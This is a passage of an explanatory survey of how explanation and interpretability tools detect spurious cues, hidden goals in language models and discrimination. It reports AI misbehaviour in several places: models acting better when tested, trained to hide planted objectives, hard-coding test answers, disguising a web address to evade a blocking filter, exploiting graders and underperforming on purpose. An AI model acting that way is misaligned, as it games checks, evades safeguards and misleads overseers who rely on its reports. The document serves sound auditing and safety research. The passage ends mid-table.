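Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a fault even when people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, trained to predict from an explanation whether a model relied on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 140 of these models and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy on that test is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

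The signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise, all added to simple computer-generated pictures of shapes.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

With the three-dimensional shapes, the second classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps for images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class. People would see nothing obviously wrong with these heatmaps.

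Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In an artificial example, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals, and pure noise scored 0.965. The Explainer Divergence Score separated them much more clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51.

This answers only part of the original criticism. The second classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the fault it was looking for, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody had pointed to it in the image. A developer who has one suspect model and doesn't know what might be wrong with it has no such training set. The results show that the explanations contain useful information, at least for simple pictures, but people still need a practical way to extract it.

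### What a heatmap leaves out

Heatmaps are best at revealing a cue that has its own place in the image, such as a tag in a corner. They are much less useful when the cue is spread across the image, like a colour tint, or when it is in the same place as the evidence the model should use, like a horse's brown coat. In a medical example from Delzer and Bender, ovarian follicles should be classified as primordial or growing by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A heatmap could highlight the follicle whether the model relies on the layers or the size.

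A counterfactual image can help here. Software changes a picture as little as it can, while keeping it realistic, until the classifier gives a different answer. If the software makes the follicle larger without adding cells, the classifier is probably using size. Delzer and Bender show this with a classifier that was supposed to recognise smiles but had learned to use a watermark. In one counterfactual the person began to smile, but in another the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became bolder, which suggested that the classifier was using the watermark.

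Making such images is difficult. Tiny changes that look like random noise can also flip a classifier's answer without showing what the classifier relies on. If the software changes several things at once, a person may not be able to tell which one mattered.

### From finding to fixing

Once developers have confirmed a spurious correlation, they can remove the cue from the data, collect examples that break the pattern, or correct the model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct a model, three of which use explanations:

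- **Deep Feature Reweighting** retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from every combination of class and cue.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction, but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
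- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** makes counterfactual images and asks a teacher to label them. Images in which only the cue has changed keep their original label and join the training data, so the network learns that the cue doesn't matter.

The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Every dataset except the follicle images had 800 training images, with as few as eight in the smallest group. The cue was tied to both classes in some versions and to only one in others. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across the four groups for six of the nine versions.

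| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (both classes) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile; watermark (one class) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair; gender (one class) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer; hospital colour (both classes) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
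| Cancer; hospital colour (one class) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle type; follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Methods that used explanations did best in eight of the nine versions, and CFKD did best in six. In the remaining version, one of the cancer tasks, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

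The comparison probably makes CFKD, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, look better than it is. CFKD was meant to have a human expert as its teacher, but these experiments used a model trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods could use. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the amount of data equal. Deep Feature Reweighting came within 1.2 points of CFKD on the follicles, the only dataset whose imbalance the researchers had not arranged. That difference means little because the test set had only about 150 images.

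The figures also depend on somebody already knowing the cue. Every method except CFKD needs labels that show which images contain it. When Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, they got usable ones for only five of the nine versions. In one of these five, SpRAy picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, but only 20% of them had it. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not already know about the cue could have done the same.

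Correcting a model with poor labels can make it less accurate. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with the labels from SpRAy.

It was also hard to tell whether a correction had worked. In most versions, the smallest group had only two validation images, so a single image could change its measured accuracy by 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender could measure the effect only because they had large test sets in which the cue no longer predicted the answer. A hospital with a similar problem would need to find such images, for example of healthy tissue from the hospital that supplied most of the cancer cases. These images would help it both test and repair the model.

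## Exposing misaligned objectives

A system can score very well by doing something its makers never wanted. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that had learned to play Atari Pinball better than people. Late in training, heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a few high-scoring switches on the table but not the flippers, which human players need to keep the ball in play.

In the games that produced these heatmaps, the network moved the ball into a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, without using the flippers. It then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and the score rose indefinitely. A real pinball machine shuts down play, or "tilts", after a few strong shoves, but the network had learned to stay within the limit in Atari's software. This was a rational way to maximise the score, although it would stop working if an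 update to the game prevented so much nudging.

Heatmaps can't show whether an unexpected strategy is a fault. As another network learned to play Breakout, its heatmaps shifted towards the corners of the playing field because it had learned to dig tunnels there. This is an efficient strategy that human players also use. Anyone who watched the pinball games closely could have seen the nudging without a heatmap, but the heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to look.

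### Chosen and acquired objectives

The pinball network did what its objective rewarded, so the fault was in the choice of objective. Health-care software has the same fault when it predicts patients' costs instead of their medical needs. Developers can sometimes find such faults by asking how a system could raise its score without doing what they want.

A model can also acquire a goal in training that nobody specified. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) examines an OpenAI language model that was further trained on inaccurate health information and then behaved badly in other ways too, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Inspecting the training objective would not reveal this. Observing the model may not reveal it either if the model behaves better when it detects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does.

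It is often unclear whether a bad habit in a language model amounts to a goal, so most experiments in this area test whether investigators can find a hidden behaviour of any kind.

### How investigators examine a language model

White-box methods need access to a model's internal workings, while black-box methods need only its inputs and outputs. One of the main white-box tools is the sparse autoencoder. At each point in a text, a layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, and a single number may play a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few features that people may be able to name. It works as follows:

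1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the list of numbers, h, at one layer for every token.
2. An encoder turns each h into scores for a much larger set of possible features, often tens of thousands or more. It keeps only the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. Each feature has a direction, which is a list as long as h. A decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h.
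4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ĥ as close to h as possible.
5. For each feature, a person or a language model reads the passages with the highest scores and describes what they have in common.
6. Researchers strengthen or remove the feature while the language model is running, which they call steering, and check whether its behaviour changes as the description suggests.

One way to measure the error in step 4 is

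error = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of h, and ‖ ‖² means squaring every number in the list and adding the squares. Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 4), the average is (0, 0), and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only the third is active, with a score of 3.5, then ĥ is (3.5, 3.5) and the error is 0.5/25, or 2%. One feature has captured nearly everything.

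Real errors can be much larger. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a single set of 65,536 features on four language models at once, and the features missed 31% to 53% of the variation in the models' activity. Evidence of a goal could be in the part they missed.

Investigators can narrow the search by comparing a model before and after training. They look for the features whose activity changed most, then steer with each one to see whether it affects the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

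Wu and Che instead compare a new model with several familiar ones. They fit the familiar models' shared features to the new model, then train a second sparse autoencoder only on the activity that those features can't reconstruct. To test the method, they planted objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six of their runs. On the Mistral model, they also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a comparison of two models, and neither ranked that feature first.

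Investigators can also question the model. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. They then gave it long tasks with a second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though those flights cost far more, and told it to keep that objective confidential.

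The original model never admitted to a secret objective, but the retrained one almost always did. Li and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall (R), the share of secret objectives that the model admits to, with precision (P), the share of its admissions that are true:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The retrained model scored an F1 of 0.98 for admitting to secret objectives, and the original scored 0. A model would score 0.98 if, for example, it admitted to 97 of 100 secret objectives and made one false admission (recall 0.97, precision 0.99). Questioning also recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

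This is an impressive result for a black-box method, but the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it had been given. A model may be unable to report an objective it acquired in training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own workings.

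### The blind teams

Researchers can test these methods by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to look for it. In a well-known test from 2025, Marks and colleagues planted the goal of pleasing the reward model, the automatic scorer that grades a language model's answers during training. They trained the language model to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

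The test included several techniques, among them sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the goal by inspecting which features were active. Black-box techniques also gave useful evidence about the model. Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things a model has learned not to say as an assistant. Li and colleagues note that supplying the opening words of the model's reply revealed partial hints of the goal.

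The test showed that investigators can find a concealed goal without knowing in advance what it is. But because it involved four teams, one model and several techniques, it could not show how much sparse autoencoders had helped. Taylor and colleagues found in another test that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### AuditBench

People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not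 to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in all.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the test it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Type | Success rate |
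|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening of the model's reply, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
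| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful versions, a separate language model wrote varied prompts and collected the replies. Without that model, the same tools worked no better than chatting.

White-box tools helped with some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that Sheshadri and colleagues had built with invented documents and the milder training against confession. On models given the stronger training, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. No tool of either type beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on this last group, which was the hardest.

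Sparse autoencoders clearly helped the agent with one model, which had learned to be sceptical about laws regulating AI. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about those subjects. But two of the black-box tools with automatic prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

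Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues identified three reasons for this "tool-to-agent gap":

- **The agent neglected the tool.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without automatic prompts, it never used it.
- **The tool distracted the agent.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these.
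- **The agent didn't see what the evidence meant.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool can therefore pass a test of its own outputs without helping an investigation. The gap may be smaller for better investigators, since Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the current leading models. A skilled person might also have made better use of the programming features.

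### Models that will not explain themselves

Comparisons like these are fair only if the black-box investigators ask good questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) addressed this by controlling what models revealed about themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy had a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. They trained a third of the copies to explain their rule faithfully and a third to describe a false rule based on other facts. The remaining third had no training in explanation.

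An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict 90 more. In most versions of the test, it also received the output of one tool. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two points.

| Extra information | Faithful explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
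| Gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the best tools were gradient attribution, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and relevance patching, a refinement based on layer-wise relevance propagation. Only these two tools improved predictions in all three conditions.

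Their advantage was clearer when Zhong and colleagues checked whether the agent had identified the right facts. For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised the F1 score on this check from 61.6% to 78.4%. The agent often learned which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds in the rule, so its predictions improved less.

The other tools mostly detected what the model represented, whether or not it affected the decision. The logit lens, for example, translates a layer's activity into the words it points towards. When Zhong and colleagues used it to score the facts in the car-buying task, 47% of the variation in the scores depended on which fact was being scored, and about 2% on whether that fact was in the hidden rule. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

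Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve on these methods. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it had raised accuracy to only one or two points above that of relevance patching.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

AuditBench had already suggested that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested this more carefully by training 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

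They then tried activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. They identified it only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into a stage of the original training, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise. The oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time with models that had learned the quirk only from another model's answers. No training method was consistently the easiest to investigate, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results.

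Comparing the model with its version from before the quirk generally gave the strongest results. Szablewski and colleagues warn that many leading models have no natural equivalent of such an earlier version. A company can use earlier versions of its own models, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect these comparisons to be less useful after broad training, because it changes many other things too.

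Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined some of the models from Pando and found that they conversed less well than the original model and that their written reasoning was noticeably different. They retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained most of their general ability, so the damage may have caused some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

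Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models. An investigating agent found the race bias more easily with any of three white-box tools, but steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. Black-box investigation worked best on models whose written reasoning often referred to the bias. A tool's performance on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

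### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to find the features that cause misbehaviour without comparing two models. They collected prompts to which one model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one. For each feature, they then estimated how much it had contributed to each answer:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity at one point in the prompt, and ā is its average activity over many prompts. The gradient, g, measures how small changes in activity would affect the loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give that answer. The first bracket is therefore how much one more unit of the feature would change the loss, and the second is how far the feature is above its usual level.

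Suppose increasing a feature by one unit lowers the loss for a bad answer by 0.5, and the feature is 2 units above its average. Then δ = −(−0.5) × 2 = 1, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the bad answer less likely. If δ for the good answer is 0.2, the difference is 0.8, meaning the feature promotes the bad answer more than the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over many pairs of answers, selected the 100 features with the largest averages and tested each by steering.

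They applied this to the model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and to a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases they found more features that could change the behaviour than by comparing two models. The same feature ranked first both times. Its activity was associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable" and was highest on emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

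Nobody had expected the two faults to share a cause, and the steering experiments are good evidence that the feature can produce both. However, the method needs examples of good and bad answers, so the researchers had to know about the faults already. The method can help explain a misaligned behaviour that someone has seen, but it can't find one that has never appeared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also did not compare it with black-box methods.

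Wu and Che came closer to discovering an unknown behaviour. Their shared features failed to account for an unusually large part of the activity of Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of the features in the unexplained part concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Steering with these features changed how often the model refused political requests and how much it wrote in terms of law and order, but did not change its answers to 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che stress that these findings describe how Qwen2.5 differs from four other models on the prompts they used. Other features might have stood out in a comparison with different models, and an unusual political slant is not necessarily a goal.

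### Checks before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, describes how the company used these methods on its own model. During most of the later training, probes checked the model's internal activity in every transcript for signs of dishonesty, cheating and other problems. An AI investigator then examined suspicious transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which translates internal activity into short English descriptions.

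In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the web address and tried again. In its written reasoning, the model called this a check on whether the network was reachable, but the autoencoder's output described a deliberate trick to get past the filter. In another case, the model described an image in detail although the image was only a placeholder, while the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication.

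Black-box checks could have caught both faults, since the disguised address was in the model's command and the investigators could see that the image was missing. The internal evidence also suggests that the model's activity distinguished these actions from honest mistakes. This matters because a developer might use one correction for a model that misreads a rule and another for one that breaks it knowingly.

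Black-box methods were less useful for detecting whether the model considered how its work would be graded during training. In some coding tasks, the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned a grader when the model's text did not, and sometimes suggested that the model was trying to exploit the grader. A black-box monitor that checked the chain of thought for references to non-existent instructions flagged far fewer cases. By both measures, such cases became more common during training. Anthropic also tried to measure awareness of grading with sparse autoencoders but couldn't.

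A higher number of flags doesn't necessarily mean that more of them are correct. Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that the model is acting on that idea. It therefore compared the descriptions with probes built by a different method, and the two broadly agreed. Anthropic also weakened the model's activity linked to graders. The model then made fewer showy remarks about its own conduct, declared less often that it was following instructions, and earned lower rewards in training.

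That is much better evidence than the descriptions alone, but the effects were mainly on style, and Anthropic saw no major increase in misaligned behaviour. The company ran these tests on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released. It has less reason to be confident about the model's awareness of being tested. Two white-box measures and direct questioning all gave high rates, but their results often differed for individual conversations.

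### From planted goals to unplanted ones

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on ordinary ones. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' answers to prompts, mostly from real users, and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The agent traced the error to the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When it changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

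Another AI agent then read the original conversations and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although investigators had used all three successfully on planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with predictors from three companies, and again after an AI agent spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

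Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. If a model has a quirk about submarines, its activity may point to submarines when nobody has mentioned them, and an investigator can notice that without understanding how the model works. But the cause of the random-number error was already in the prompt, so nothing looked unusual. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among edits that did change a behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

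A tool's success at finding planted goals is therefore weak evidence that it would find a goal that developed by itself. Such a goal might still stand out if it affected many unrelated conversations, but it might not if it developed gradually, along with everything else the model learned. Failure to find planted goals may be more informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that can't recover a simple rule under favourable conditions are unlikely to solve harder problems in real models. The damage that Wang and colleagues found is a reason to be cautious about that argument, at least for the logit lens.

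The negative result from Karvonen and colleagues has limits too. They studied odd behaviours in general, few of which involved anything like a goal, and they chose ones that somebody could explain by editing a prompt. Black-box experiments already work well for those behaviours and cost about one or two dollars per investigation. White-box tools would be more valuable for questions that editing a prompt can't settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude steering, since it would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. Developers looking for unplanted goals can use steering, which produced the strongest internal evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic.

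## Detecting discrimination

A model may treat groups of people unequally because it has learned a spurious correlation or because its developers chose the wrong objective. Such unequal treatment is a difference between groups, so it is often invisible in any single decision, whereas a website tag can be seen in a single horse photo.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. Someone who suspects a model of discrimination could ask three separate questions:

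- Does the model use a protected attribute?
- Does it use a proxy variable, meaning an input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute?
- Do its decisions or errors differ between groups without a good justification?

A faithful explanation can show whether a model uses a protected attribute. It can also show that the model relies on postcodes, but people need data on the racial makeup of each postcode to know whether postcode is a proxy for race. To find out whether outcomes differ, they need an outcome audit, which compares decisions or errors across groups. Whether a difference is justified depends partly on facts, such as who repays their loans, and partly on law and ethics.

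### Discrimination by postcode

Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 80% of applicants live in the north of the city, compared with 20% in group B. The lender's model approves everyone in the north and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north (approved) | 400 | 100 |
| Live in the south (refused) | 100 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

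Group B's approval rate is only 0.25 times group A's. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an article by Kusner and Loftus that describes the "80% rule" from US employment policy, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here that would mean approving at least 64% of group B.

The model approves applicants who live in the north of the city and refuses those who live in the south. Group is not an input, so a feature attribution method such as Shapley values assigns it zero and attributes everything to postcode. Because the model approves half of all applicants, living in the north adds 0.5 to the output and living in the south subtracts 0.5, whichever group the applicant belongs to. This explanation is perfectly faithful to the model, and somebody who knows the city might find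 it suspicious. But only data on applicants' groups can show that the model refuses 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

In the same data, postcode is a strong proxy for group. Guessing that every northern applicant belongs to group A and every southern applicant to group B would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Real addresses can also predict race fairly accurately, according to a 2018 paper by Loftus and colleagues in the same reader.

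Removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", offers little protection because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Removing the proxies as well can leave very little data. Kusner and Loftus point out that even a defendant's number of previous offences may reflect racial bias in policing.

An explanation can also reveal discrimination that a simple outcome audit misses. A second model might approve group A's northern applicants and group B's southern ones. If that amounts to 80% of each group, the overall approval rates are equal, even though the model uses group directly and treats neighbours differently because of it. A faithful explanation would show this, as would an audit that compared applicants by group and postcode together.

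Another common test is to change a person's group, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. The original postcode model would pass this test. Kusner and Loftus prefer to ask what the person's other data would have been if they had belonged to the other group. For example, if landlords in the north had long turned away members of group B, a southern applicant from that group might have lived in the north and received a loan if they had belonged to the other group. To answer such questions, researchers need a model of cause and effect in society, and they usually cannot determine from data alone which model is right.

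### Deciding which differences matter

The lender might defend its approval rates by saying northern applicants are more likely to repay. To judge that defence, an auditor has to choose a measure of fairness. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes three common measures. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Equal opportunity requires the model to identify the same share of qualified people in each group. Equalised odds requires this and equal false positive rates. Another measure, calibration, requires a given prediction to be equally likely to come true in every group.

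These measures can conflict. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts, violated equalised odds, and accused it of racial discrimination. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated. An invented example shows how both could be right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted to be rearrested | 50, of whom 40 were | 20, of whom 16 were |
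| Predicted not to be rearrested | 50, of whom 10 were | 80, of whom 16 were |
| Share of each prediction that came true | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms among people not rearrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

Both predictions are equally reliable in the two groups, but innocent members of group A are over three times as likely to be flagged. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that a model can equalize both measures only in special cases, such as when it makes no mistakes or when the groups have the same underlying rate.

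Explaining COMPAS could not settle which measure matters more. In medicine, the right measure also depends on the patients and on the consequences of each kind of error. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models already in use were biased. Outcome audits therefore also require judgement, including about which outcome to measure.

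### A health programme that predicted costs

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used algorithm seriously underestimated the needs of Black patients.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared an algorithm's risk scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for a programme that provides extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients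 with the same score.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and past costs, but not race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the explanation for the disparity in the algorithm's objective, which outside researchers usually can't see. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

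The algorithm understated Black patients' needs, although it looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But because of unequal access to care, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions made them seem healthier than they were.

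The researchers found the problem by comparing patients' health, and explained it by examining the algorithm's objective. An auditor who looked only at costs would have missed the problem. A list of the algorithm's most important inputs would have been less useful, since a sensible model of medical need would probably also use past costs and diagnoses.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

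| Predicted outcome | Black patients in the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones.

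The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score.

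### Causes outside the model

The objective explains why the algorithm gave Black patients low scores, but not why their care cost less. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some cases also need a "socio-structural" explanation, which describes how institutions, laws, norms and economic conditions contribute to a model's outputs. They think explaining the health algorithm alone would probably have highlighted costs, but not the history of exclusion and poor access to care that lowered them.

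An example from Alan Garfinkel shows what such an explanation adds. A teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it for an original and thoughtful exam. The quality of her work does not fully explain her grade, because other exams could have been original and thoughtful too. She got the A because hers was the best and the teacher allowed only one.

Smart and Kasirzadeh also imagine a hiring model that deducts 0.1 points for each year of a long career break. Suppose 40% of women have breaks averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of men have breaks averaging one year. The average deduction is then 0.10 points for women and 0.01 for men. The structural explanation for this tenfold difference is that society expects women to do more of the childcare. This explanation gives the employer a reason to doubt that a career break indicates lower ability, and perhaps to limit how much continuous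 experience counts.

Developers can sometimes repair a model without fully understanding the social causes of its bias. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons for Black patients' lower healthcare costs, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination and distrust of the health system. They removed most of the measured bias without establishing how much each reason contributed, though they did need to know that cost was a poor measure of these patients' need.

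Knowledge of social structure can also help people question the replacement measure. If patients with poor access to care receive fewer diagnoses, a model that counts diagnosed conditions will underestimate their needs too. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these explanations are not always useful, and that many developers lack the training, time or incentives to produce them.

### Claims that explanations make AI fairer

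*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven common claims. The table summarises these claims and some of the survey's objections to them.

| Claimed benefit of explanations | Objection |
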